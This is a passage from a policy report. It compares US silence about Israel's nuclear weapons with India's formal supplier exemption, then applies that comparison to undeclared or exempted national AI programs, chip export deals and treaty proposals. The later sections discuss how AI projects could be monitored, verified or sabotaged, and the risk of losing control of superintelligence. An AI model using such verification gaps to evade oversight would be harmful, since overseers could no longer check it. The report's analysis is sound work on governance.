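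Let b be the bystander's net benefit from having a bomb, d the extra security a bomb gives it if the violator has one too, and Ω the value the bystander places on each state that obeys the rule. The enforcer faces a dilemma when b < Ω < b + d. In that range, the bystander builds a bomb if it knows the violator has one, but abstains if it knows the violator doesn't.

If the enforcer publishes nothing, the bystander has to guess. With probability p, the possible violator had too little to gain from a bomb and never built one. With probability (1 − p)(1 − q), it built one and the enforcer, which has strong leverage with probability q, was too weak to make it stop. The bystander abstains if

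p(Ω − b) + (1 − p)(1 − q)(Ω − b − d) > 0.

With made-up values of Ω = 3, b = 2, d = 3 and q = 0.5, the sum is 0.6 when p is 0.8, but −0.2 when p is 0.4. Silence therefore works only while the bystander thinks a hidden bomb is fairly unlikely. The enforcer should hide a bomb if it cannot eliminate it and publication, but not silence, would lead the bystander to build its own. Otherwise it should publish.

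To keep the algebra simple, Carnegie and Carson assume that a state's willingness to obey does not depend on how many others obey. Their model therefore leaves out pessimism, and its formal result depends on fear of a rival's bomb. They support the claim about pessimism with historical evidence instead.

The model was tested on thirteen cases of secret nuclear programs, using declassified records of what American officials believed at the time. The United States hid what it knew about five of them: Israel, India before its 1998 tests, Pakistan, South Africa, and Iraq before 1990. In each case, officials thought that the program was irreversible and that other states would respond to it. They publicized the other eight. Officials leaked news of South Korea's program because they expected Seoul to give way, and it suspended the program in December 1976. They did not expect Brazil to stop its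 program, but they exposed it because they thought Argentina was unlikely to respond with a bomb.

The records do show concern about the wider norm. A February 1969 State Department planning memo warned that if Israel's capability became known, other capable countries "would be less likely to sign the NPT." A 1985 intelligence assessment held that the norm "may become psychologically harder to breach the longer it persists overtly unbroken."

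This evidence shows that officials believed silence worked, but not whether it did. The coding of Israel also simplifies the record. Carnegie and Carson describe Washington as convinced that Israel would not give way, but in 1969 the Pentagon wanted to withhold the Phantom jets, and Kissinger thought that leverage might get Israel to sign the treaty. Officials who did not want a fight with Israel had a reason to write that one would be futile. A simpler explanation, that Washington protected its friends, fits Israel but not Iraq or India, neither of which was an American ally.

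The model also depends on real doubt about whether a state has the bomb, and doubt about Israel did not last. *The New York Times* reported in July 1970 that American officials assumed Israel had the bomb or its parts, and in 1995 Syria's delegate said that everyone knew. By then p had fallen close to zero, and the model predicts that a frightened neighbor would start building its own bomb. Egypt did not, perhaps because it had too much to lose, or perhaps because official confirmation matters even when everybody already knows.

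An Arab League statement from March 2008 gives some support to the second explanation. According to Daily News Egypt's *Arab League will call for leaving nuclear treaty*, the League declared that Arab states would announce their withdrawal from the NPT "as soon as Israel announces it has nuclear weapons." Ynet's *Arab ministers condemn Israeli 'crimes of war'* reported the same threat. The ministers were evidently willing to stay in the treaty while Israel had nuclear weapons, as long as Israel did not announce them.

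Carnegie and Carson also argue that if governments know the enforcer sometimes conceals another state's bomb, they may suspect bombs that do not exist and arm against them. The United States had concealed what it knew about Iraq's program in the 1980s, and other governments learned how far the program had advanced only after the 1991 war. Carnegie and Carson suggest that such fears helped persuade governments to give the IAEA stronger powers.

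### The case for writing it down

Opponents of silence call it hypocrisy with no conditions attached. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, counts hypocrisy among the social constraints that help explain why even a dominant power often fails to get its way. The Munich Security Conference warns that critics use charges of double standards to attack the very idea of universal rules, and that ignoring the charges breeds cynicism. The State Department ignores such charges almost completely when it refers questions about Israel's weapons to Israel.

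Charges of hypocrisy can also help a rule. *Limitations of hypocrisy as a strategy of critique in international politics* notes that such charges can be a "weapon of the weak" and sometimes improve a state's behavior. Arab governments have used Israel's case this way by demanding that Israel join the treaty.

A written exception can include limits that outsiders can read, such as the reporting and consultation terms in India's waiver. Israel's restraint also has terms, but other governments cannot read or enforce them. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because the terms India accepted do not limit its arsenal.

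Putting an exception in writing also gives institutions something to judge. Lesch argues in *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* that violations can develop a norm when courts and commissions rule on them. European human rights bodies defined torture in the 1960s and 1970s while judging cases against Greece and the United Kingdom. The suppliers' long argument over India had a modest effect of this kind by producing lists of what a state outside the NPT should do before it could buy reactors or join the group. The United States has not taken part in a comparable argument about Israel in any institution.

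Open exceptions carry their own danger because governments have to defend them. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) distinguishes breaking a rule from contesting it. A rule can survive violations, and even gain strength, if other states condemn them or the violator defends its conduct as a special case. Disputes over a rule's application to a particular situation usually clarify it, but disputes over its validity, meaning whether anyone ought to obey it, tend to weaken it.

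Their examples are the responsibility to protect, a principle about preventing mass atrocities, and the international ban on whaling. Governments have mostly argued about when the responsibility to protect applies, which has strengthened it. The argument over whaling shifted to whether the ban was justified, which weakened it. In *International Norm Disputes*, Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023) found that norms stay robust under arguments about how they apply, as long as these arguments do not become permanent. In their contemporary cases, disputes shifted to the norms' validity because of how fair governments thought the procedures of international institutions were.

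The Bush administration contested the application of the supply rule. It argued that India deserved an exception, not that states in general may build nuclear weapons, so this research would predict limited damage. The procedure was a weak point, however, because 146 NPT members did not belong to the suppliers' group and had no vote, by Perkovich's count in *Global implications of the U.S.-India deal*. The North Korean diplomat who cited India's treatment in 2008 said he was not comparing the two countries, but pointing out that Washington could treat any state differently once it decided to. That comes close to denying that the rule is a rule, although North Korea had already announced its withdrawal from the treaty. The argument has also lasted, because India and Pakistan have been trying to join the suppliers' group since 2016.

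Washington never publicly argued for an exception for Israel, and in 2000 it even accepted a call for Israel to join the NPT. The stated rule stayed intact, and Arab governments kept describing Israel's position as unacceptable. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann argue that such objections help sustain a norm.

Experiments in *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt 2025) suggest that a claim to a justified exception is harder to rebut than a denial. Morse and Pratt told members of the American public, and foreign policy professionals recruited through LinkedIn, about governments accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. Support for punishment fell when the accused government denied the facts or said that special circumstances made the law inapplicable. Attacking the law itself had no significant effect. Among the public, a rebuttal from an international organization fully canceled the effect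 of a denial but only part of the effect of claiming special circumstances.

The experiments did not cover nuclear trade, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, but the results suggest why India's case is awkward for the suppliers. Inspectors could disprove a false denial, but not the claim that a country is special, which other countries can also make.

Other scholars would expect neither route to do the norms much harm. *The stability of the nuclear nonproliferation norm* argues that the norm is fairly independent and shapes what states do even while people argue about it. Percy and Sandholtz (2022), in *Why norms rarely die*, reject most claims that norms have died. Lantis and Wunderlich (2018), in *Resiliency dynamics of norm clusters*, find that a norm is more resilient when it belongs to a larger group of related norms, as the NPT's norms do.

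The suppliers' rule requiring full-scope safeguards has survived a hard test. Panke and Petersohn argue that a precise norm is likely to die when its challengers are stronger than its defenders and the surrounding conditions are changing, because nobody can reinterpret it. The suppliers' rule was precise, and the group's most powerful member challenged it, but the suppliers kept it with one named exception. However, Fazal and Gunitsky point out in *How Norms Die* that challenges "at the edges" can also weaken a norm, so the rule's survival since 2008 does not prove that it is unharmed.

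### The two records side by side

The table blames each route only for harm beyond what the state's weapons would have caused anyway.

| Measure of damage | Silence about Israel | Exemption for India |
|---|---|---|
| Other states seek weapons or leave the NPT | Small. No neighbor left, and silence may have kept Egypt in; Iraq and Libya had other motives for seeking a bomb. Low confidence | Small. No state left, but Pakistan gained another reason to build weapons. Moderate confidence |
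| Members refuse new obligations | Moderate. Egypt stays out of several agreements, and the 2015 review conference failed. Low confidence, because the arsenal may explain most of this | Small. At least one government delayed an Additional Protocol, but many others adopted one. Moderate confidence |
| Suppliers drop their restraint | None visible. Fairly high confidence | Moderate. Objections to China's reactor sales to Pakistan lost force, though the rules on enrichment tightened. Moderate confidence |
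| The written rule changes | None. High confidence | Moderate. One named exception, which the suppliers can withdraw only by consensus. High confidence |

If "small" counts as one point and "moderate" as two, the silence scores three and the exemption six. With equal weights, India's exemption is clearly worse. It looks even worse to anyone who cares most about written rules, or to anyone who cares most about the number of nuclear-armed states and believes that silence kept even one Arab government from seeking a bomb.

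Tacit tolerance would come out worse on these scores only if refused obligations counted more than four times as much as either supplier restraint or the written rule. That weighting is high but not absurd, because the treaty depends on its members' consent and inspectors need their cooperation to find secret programs, whereas the suppliers' guidelines only supplement the treaty.

The scores are also open to argument. Someone might rate the harm to members' cooperation as large (three points). If that person also thought that China would have sold the reactors anyway and that a single exception hardly matters, the exemption would drop to one point on each of those measures, and the two routes would tie at four. Blaming the silence for everything Israel's arsenal provoked, including part of the war with Iran, would put its score well ahead, but that would be a judgment on the arsenal rather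 than the silence.

An assessment in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists finds that nuclear trade with India did not grow as critics had feared, but that the double standard did lasting damage to nonproliferation norms. The finding about trade is much easier to confirm. Critics often cite India and Israel together, so it is hard to tell how much of the resulting distrust each case caused. For example, in an opinion article for a Pakistani think tank, Shahid (2026) treats Israel's undeclared warheads and a recent Canadian nuclear deal with India as one continuing double standard.

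### What else differed between the two cases

When Nixon met Meir, the NPT had not yet taken effect, and neither the suppliers' group nor the American sanctions laws existed. Washington's silence about Israel's nuclear program left the written rules unchanged partly because there were almost none to change. By contrast, the India deal reversed a rule that the United States had itself persuaded the other suppliers to adopt, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in 2007.

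A mature set of rules can also withstand more damage. Carnegie and Carson think norms are most fragile when they are young, because each violation is then stronger evidence that few states obey. By the time of the India deal, nearly every state had joined the NPT, and Perkovich (2004), in *Strengthening non-proliferation rules and norms*, called the remaining gap a "three state problem." If a state had received a similar waiver in 1970, many governments might have been discouraged from joining. The timing of India's exemption therefore made it look worse when judged by the written rule but probably milder in every other respect.

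The silence has lasted 57 years and the waiver 18. Resentment of Israel's treatment has had about four more decades to build up, so a fair comparison of harm per year would make the silence look even less damaging. But a precedent can do its damage late, when another state is in a position to use it. Review conferences are little help in detecting such effects. According to *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026), they have been deadlocked for 16 years, almost as long as the waiver has existed.

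India had also tested nuclear weapons openly, so exempting it revealed no secret. Its main rivals could not respond to the waiver by giving up a promise not to build nuclear weapons, because China was already a recognized nuclear-weapon state and Pakistan had never joined the NPT. Israel's neighbors had made that promise and could have given it up if Israel had received a similar exemption.

The arrangements also differed in substance, since India got nuclear trade while Israel got freedom from American pressure. Some of the harm to supplier restraint may therefore come from supplying reactors and fuel rather than from putting the permission in writing.

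Finally, the two cases affected each other. The Forward reported in 2006 that critics expected the India deal to revive calls for a Middle East without nuclear weapons. The same month, an international commission on weapons of mass destruction recommended, among 60 proposals, that Israel stop making such weapons. Israel complicated India's case by asking the suppliers for general criteria.

Two cases are too few to separate the effect of the route from the effect of the state. Comparing India before and after its 1998 tests does not solve this problem. Carnegie and Carson count India among the programs that Washington once hid, but India ended that period itself with the tests, which changed much else at the same time. Pakistan's case does not settle the question either, because its yearly certificates mixed silence with written law.

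### If the two states had swapped treatment

Suppose that the suppliers had openly exempted Israel in 2008, and that after India's 1998 tests the United States had lifted its sanctions, stopped discussing India's weapons and left every supply rule alone.

Defenders of silence would predict serious trouble in the Middle East. A formal exemption for Israel would have confirmed its arsenal, and Arab governments had threatened that year to leave the NPT if Israel announced one. Even a few departures would have done more harm than anything that followed India's waiver. These defenders would expect little damage from silently tolerating India's arsenal, since India's neighbors had already seen its tests and the suppliers' rule would have survived without an exception.

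Supporters of written exceptions would predict protests but few withdrawals from the treaty. An Arab government that withdrew would lose access to nuclear trade and probably some American support, and it would invite suspicion that it wanted a bomb. The waiver might also have required Israel to make public commitments on testing, exports and perhaps plutonium, and its neighbors could have held it to them. Supporters would expect the greater loss in India, where eight more reactors would have stayed outside safeguards. Short of fuel, India would have kept looking for suppliers willing to stretch the old exceptions, as Russia did at Tarapur in 2001, and the rule could have weakened without anyone voting to change it.

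The Arab League risked little by threatening that its members would leave the treaty if Israel announced it had nuclear weapons, because Israel had no intention of doing so. The members would probably not have left as a group, but the threat was public, and some would have found it hard to do nothing. The prediction of trouble in the Middle East is therefore the stronger one, even if only one or two governments would have left. Supporters of written exceptions have a good point about safeguards in India, but under silent tolerance the suppliers would not have made an exception for a named country, and China would have had one less argument for selling reactors to Pakistan.

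Openly exempting either Israel or India would thus probably have done more damage than silence. The difference would probably have been much larger for Israel, mostly because several of its regional rivals had promised in the NPT not to build nuclear weapons and could withdraw that promise, while India's two main rivals already had the bomb.

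## Could silence work for an undeclared national AI program?

In 1969 Washington agreed to overlook Israel's nuclear weapons program, shortly before the Nonproliferation Treaty barred most of its members from having such weapons. No treaty bans states from building frontier AI, so a government that builds it secretly today breaks no comparable rule. Other governments therefore have no violation to overlook and no general rule to make an exception to, and can only judge how dangerous the program looks.

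The lack of a treaty could help an undeclared AI program for a while. Israel had its first nuclear device by 1967, before the NPT took effect, and never joined. Judging by that timeline, a country that builds a powerful AI program before governments agree on limits could also refuse to join the resulting treaty, and would be in much the same legal position as Israel.

### The rules in late 2026

Governments have so far agreed mostly on ways to talk about AI. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts that all 193 UN members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, which commits them to more cooperation. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance to build agreement. Neither body can inspect or forbid a project. The European Union's AI Act binds developers but exempts systems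 used only for military or national security purposes, and a government would probably describe an undeclared program that way.

World leaders disagreed about further controls on AI when they met at the UN in September 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI and more safeguards. Less than an hour later, President Trump said that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control it (Borenstein, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026). Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, then proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety. He thought it was too late to ask for a pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). Framework conventions usually state general aims and leave firm limits to later agreements, so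 a program could stay lawful for years after countries signed one.

The United States and China have gone a little further with each other. In late September, they announced an agreement to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) likens the channel to the nuclear hotline. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump agreed to the channel but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

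An incident channel works poorly for an undeclared program. If the program caused a serious accident, its government could not warn others without revealing the program.

### How treaty proposals would treat outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, has published a detailed draft of a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone if developers build it with present methods. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist yet. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of such an agreement.

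The draft would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used to measure a run's size. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10²². Members would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computing as the ban would allow.

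Scher and colleagues say their first article is stronger than Article I of the NPT. NPT members promise not to help others get nuclear weapons, while members of the AI coalition would also have to help stop outsiders, or at least not get in the way. In a footnote, they list India, Pakistan and Israel among the states that acquired nuclear weapons despite the NPT, and argue that one superintelligence built outside the agreement would be as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. The draft therefore makes no allowance for an AI equivalent of a holdout state.

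| | NPT | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| A state that never joins | The treaty does not bind it | Members deny it AI chips and the equipment to make them |
| A state that leaves | Three months' notice | Twelve months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large chip clusters |
| Suspected secret work by a member | The IAEA can ask for a special inspection | Inspectors get access within 24 hours if the United States and China both approve |
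| Use of force | No provision | Any member may use it as a last resort, against members and outsiders |

Under this draft, the coalition would assume that any unauthorized development above the limits was aimed at superintelligence, so a government could not benefit from doubt about its intentions. A member that attacked a project would have to publish a statement identifying the activities it had targeted, which would end any silence about them.

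In a November 2025 post on states that refuse to join the coalition, MIRI recommends both rewards and penalties. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer countries would get help with the costs. Outsiders would face import bans on their AI services. MIRI cites two nuclear precedents: North Korea, which most of the world sanctioned, and Iran, whose program other states repeatedly sabotaged. The post does not discuss Israel and India, which are less encouraging precedents for MIRI's plan because they suggest that a leading power will make an exception for a state it values.

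The draft leaves some room for such favoritism, because either the United States or China could block an inspection of a friendly country's facilities. But neither could keep the matter private the way Nixon and Meir did, because the coalition's technical staff would have to give everything they learned to both governments. Any member could also act alone on credible evidence of a dangerous project, so an American president who shielded an ally from inspectors could not promise that China would take no action.

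### What kept the silence about Israel going

The nuclear record suggests four reasons why the silence about Israel has lasted. These reasons and the comparisons with AI based on them are inferences.

- The evidence, including the flash of 1979, stayed ambiguous enough for officials to avoid a public conclusion.
- The weapons had value without a demonstration, because Israel's neighbors believed in them anyway.
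- Only two governments had to cooperate, and both wanted quiet.
- The arsenal changed slowly, and its estimated size was the same in 2026 as in 2021.

### What outsiders can see

Frontier AI needs buildings that are hard to miss. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes warehouses of specialized chips that use as much power as small cities. Epoch AI finds these sites through company announcements, news reports and satellite images. It then estimates their power and computing capacity from the images, permits and company disclosures, as its *Methodology* explains. Cooling equipment is especially revealing, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* says the group can estimate capacity "within surprisingly narrow margins." In November 2026, it also published a study of Huawei's Horinger data center in China.

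Some estimates have wider margins of error. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that a site's actual cooling capacity may be double or half what Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI also misses some smaller sites. Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several ways to check compliance with future AI agreements.

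Satellite images show how big a site is but reveal little about what its chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Scher and colleagues therefore propose starting with continuing physical access to the chips for inspectors, and developing tamper-resistant monitoring devices to replace some of the visits. Outsiders also have no direct way to measure an unreleased model, so they have to rely on the developer's word, a leak or espionage.

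A government could hardly deny having a huge data center, but it could stay vague about the center's purpose for a long time. Dimona was similar, since foreign governments could photograph the reactor but couldn't tell how many bombs Israel had.

Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet. They expect a determined intelligence service to notice a big effort, but are less confident that it would notice a few researchers working on ordinary hardware. With present methods, an undeclared program at the frontier would probably be an open secret, at least among the major powers. That alone would not rule out silence, since Israel's arsenal has been an open secret for decades.

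### Useful without a demonstration

A state could benefit a lot from AI that it never shows anyone, by using it to write software, analyze intelligence or speed up its own research. In this respect, silence suits AI better than it suits nuclear weapons, because their main use is to frighten people who know about them.

Much of AI's economic value, however, comes from wide use, and once companies and the public use a model, they soon learn what it can do. A government could keep quiet about a system built for its spies or weapons laboratories, but it would give up much of the commercial return if it stayed silent about its best general-purpose model. It might release a weaker version and stay silent about the stronger one. Rivals would then know that the program existed but would have to guess how far ahead it was.

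An unseen model would also be an unreliable deterrent. Israel's neighbors knew roughly what an Israeli bomb would do without seeing one, because they had seen what American and Soviet bombs did. Nobody outside a new AI project has comparable knowledge of its best model. Rivals might dismiss the model and not be deterred, or they might greatly overestimate its power.

### Who would have to keep quiet

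More people would have to know than in 1969, but perhaps not too many for silence to work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and think a few hundred of them are critical. They cite the head of an Amazon laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the money to develop a frontier model. Many more people would build the data center, supply its power and deliver its chips.

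Chips matter most for secrecy. MIRI notes that Nvidia designs most advanced chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and a single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. A country outside this supply chain would probably need foreign chips for a frontier program, and the governments that license those exports would have a good chance of learning about it. Washington was in a comparable position when it sold Israel Phantom jets, because it knew about Israel's nuclear program and Israel badly wanted the jets.

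Leaks would not necessarily end the silence. Vanunu's disclosures about Dimona did not end Israel's, and Israel abducted him and imprisoned him for 18 years. Scher and colleagues point out that the NPT and the IAEA's safeguards offer informants no protection against their own governments. Their draft would require members to offer asylum to people who expose secret AI projects, and would give them a confidential way to report. This would make leaks more likely and send them directly to officials whose job is to respond.

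Silence would also require every government able to expose or attack the program to want it kept quiet, which is a harder condition to meet. The United States might well overlook an ally's project, as it did Israel's nuclear program. China would have no such reason to stay quiet, and could publish what it knew or raise it in the new talks with Washington. Likewise, China might well overlook a project it favored, but the United States could expose it. The Soviet Union was in a similar position during the Cold War, but it did not have to fear that Israel's bomb would make its own arsenal obsolete.

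### A capability that changes within months

An understanding about a stable arsenal can last for decades without revision. AI is much less stable. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take only 10²² in a little over four years. The training run would drop from the draft's threshold for a ban to its threshold for monitoring, though the model would be just as capable.

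The change may be faster still. A December 2025 MIRI analysis suggested that the cost of matching abilities others have already reached might fall by a factor of 60 a year, in which case the same drop would take less than 14 months. The draft agreement would restrict research to try to slow this progress, but a tacit understanding probably would not. Physical capacity also grows quickly. According to Epoch AI, the largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years.

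The best reason to doubt that silence could last is probably that an understanding about AI would need regular revision. A government might agree not to ask about an ally's program that was well behind the leading companies, then find a year or two later that the program had become far more dangerous. To update the terms, the two governments would have to discuss what the program could do, which they had agreed not to discuss. Kissinger and Rabin never settled what "introduce" meant, and they could leave it vague because Israel's position would look much the same the following year.

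### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang describe another way for states to restrain each other without a treaty. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed itself.

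The argument is that rivals would try to disable any state's superintelligence project before it succeeded, because that state could dominate everyone else if it controlled the superintelligence and would put everyone in danger if it lost control. If every government expected this, none would make an open bid for dominance.

Rivals could respond in escalating steps, starting with spying and moving on to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary. Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's centrifuges. They also doubt that a state could protect a project by putting it underground. Doing so would add years of construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers would still be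 a threat. They believe MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' situation.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare MAIM with Cold War deterrence and Stuxnet. The comparison with the silence about Israel is this report's inference. Both arrangements can work without a treaty, but their requirements are nearly opposite. Nixon and Meir left their understanding unspoken in public, while MAIM requires every side to know that the others are ready to attack. Rivals also have to know enough about a project to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand openness, including inspections. They suggest that AI systems could do some of the inspecting and report only whether a site was obeying the limits, so that no foreign official would see its secrets.

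*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that this kind of deterrence could prevent a race but objects that it risks military escalation. If developers made their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Researchers at MIRI wrote in April 2025 that the proposal would need changes to meet the conditions for deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that setting the threshold for an attack is one of the problems with no purely technical solution. An undeclared program would make that problem worse, because rivals would not know what the program could do when deciding whether it had crossed the threshold.

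States have attacked some of their rivals' nuclear programs but not others. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's program in the early 1960s. It did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb Iraq's reactor in 1981, and both Israel and the United States have bombed Iranian nuclear sites. An undeclared AI program might therefore survive because its rivals feared a war, even if none of them had agreed to tolerate it.

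### What rivals would assume

Silence could plausibly keep rivals calmer than an announcement would. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an American project that declared superintelligence as its goal would alarm China and provoke countermeasures. A government that said nothing would at least spare rival leaders a public challenge. Israel's silence about its bomb probably made it easier for Arab leaders to tolerate for the same reason.

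But most of what these proposals say about secrecy suggests that silence would not work. Hendrycks and colleagues write that "rumors alone can spark fears" that a rival is fortifying its data centers for a dangerous project. They also think that a treaty to pause AI development would fail without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work and continue its own. MIRI expects governments that discover an unauthorized project to try to sabotage it. If they were not sure they could stop it, they might abandon the agreement and race to develop AI themselves.

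Carnegie and Carson's model of hidden nuclear programs helps explain why AI could be harder to keep quiet about, although they did not design it for AI. Let p again be the probability that a rival never built a weapon, and d the extra security that a bystander's own weapon would bring if the rival did have one. With the same made-up values as before for everything else, the bystander holds back only if

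p > (d − 1)/(d + 1).

If d is 3, a government has to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival built nothing, and if d is 9, more than 80 percent sure. A government that thought superintelligence could give one state lasting control over all the others would choose a very high value of d. Even a modest suspicion could then lead it to start its own program, and visible data centers and unreleased models would give it plenty of grounds for suspicion.

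Rivals would also worry about accidents. Israel's neighbors mostly had to judge whether Israel would use its bombs deliberately, and its long restraint gave them some evidence. An AI project could endanger other countries even if its government meant no harm, because the developers might lose control of the AI. Rivals could infer little about the safety of the newest model from the government's years of good behavior. They would want test results and some account of the safeguards, which the government could not provide while refusing to discuss the program.

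A program well behind the frontier might still be quietly tolerated, as Israel's nuclear program was, especially if it belonged to a close ally of the country that supplied its chips. Other powers would have little to fear from it, and the supplier could learn about it privately. If the program caught up with the frontier, however, the supplier's silence would no longer reassure anyone else. Rivals would have good reason to suspect that the supplier was hiding a danger or had missed one.

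## Could a negotiated exemption work for an acknowledged national AI program?

India's exemption set aside an existing rule. Governments would have to agree to limit frontier AI before a country that openly builds it could seek an exemption.

Such a government probably does need foreign chips, though, and the United States controls exports of the best ones. Since 2025 Washington has let some countries buy them under certain conditions. These arrangements are trade permissions, not exemptions from a ban, because a country that Washington turns down breaks no treaty if it trains a frontier model on chips it already has or can get elsewhere. They are still the closest existing parallel to India's bargain, because in both cases a supplier relaxed its rules for a named country in return for promises.

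### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, put new controls on the weights of some closed models. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a closed model is one whose developer has not published them.

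The rule sorted countries into three tiers. A small group of close allies could buy chips with few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Everyone else, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), was in the middle tier and faced national caps. Buyers there could get more chips by meeting American security standards. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the aim as giving access to those "willing to abide by certain safety and security mitigations."

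Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply. On May 13, after protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write another. In July 2026 a senior Commerce official told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement. BIS did not formally repeal the rule until that November, so for eighteen months companies had to decide for themselves how seriously to take it, as the law firm Pillsbury pointed out.

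A press release was therefore enough to end the tiers in practice, while India's waiver has lasted since 2008.

### The Gulf agreements

The Trump administration preferred deals with individual partners. Its May 2025 framework with the UAE includes a one-gigawatt data center in Abu Dhabi, the first part of a planned five-gigawatt cluster, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The administration also reached an AI agreement with Saudi Arabia.

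In November 2025 the US administration allowed the companies G42 (UAE) and Humain (Saudi Arabia) each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, which Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) called Nvidia's most advanced chip. The Commerce Department made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* did not spell out. According to Morgan Lewis, some UAE companies had already adapted to American requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion.

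At a plausible sustained rate of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 35,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in about eight hours. MIRI's draft treaty would ban any larger run.

In July 2026 the United States went further for the UAE. Under the rule in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these buyers no longer need licenses for AI chips they use in the country:

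- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces;
- G42 and a related company, Core42, until April 6, 2027;
- eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their subsidiaries.

Anyone else needs a license or has to ask BIS for approval by name. After April, G42 and Core42 must apply again unless they have "become U.S. companies," a phrase the rule does not define.

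As with India, Washington was rewarding a strategic partner when it eased export controls for the UAE. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support during the American campaign against Iran and its promise to invest in data centers in the United States. It also cites the UAE's status as a "Major Defense Partner," which only India already had when the UAE received it in 2024.

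The UAE's terms are looser than India's. Its armed forces can buy the same chips as its companies, while India may use imported fuel only in safeguarded civilian plants. The UAE arrangement also needed no other government's consent and no vote in Congress.

*Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reports that critics fear the UAE's computing power could be rented to China. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify. The rule also promises favorable review of chip exports involving MGX, a state-backed investment firm. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from a company affiliated with the Trump family, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In a suppliers' group, other governments could have objected or demanded conditions before the decision took effect.

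Saudi Arabia has received less favorable treatment but is still expanding its computing capacity. In October 2026 Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, added 84 megawatts of computing to its Nvidia deal. Of those, 50 are for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Chips inside a country's borders may therefore add little to its national program.

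### China and the rule of November 2026

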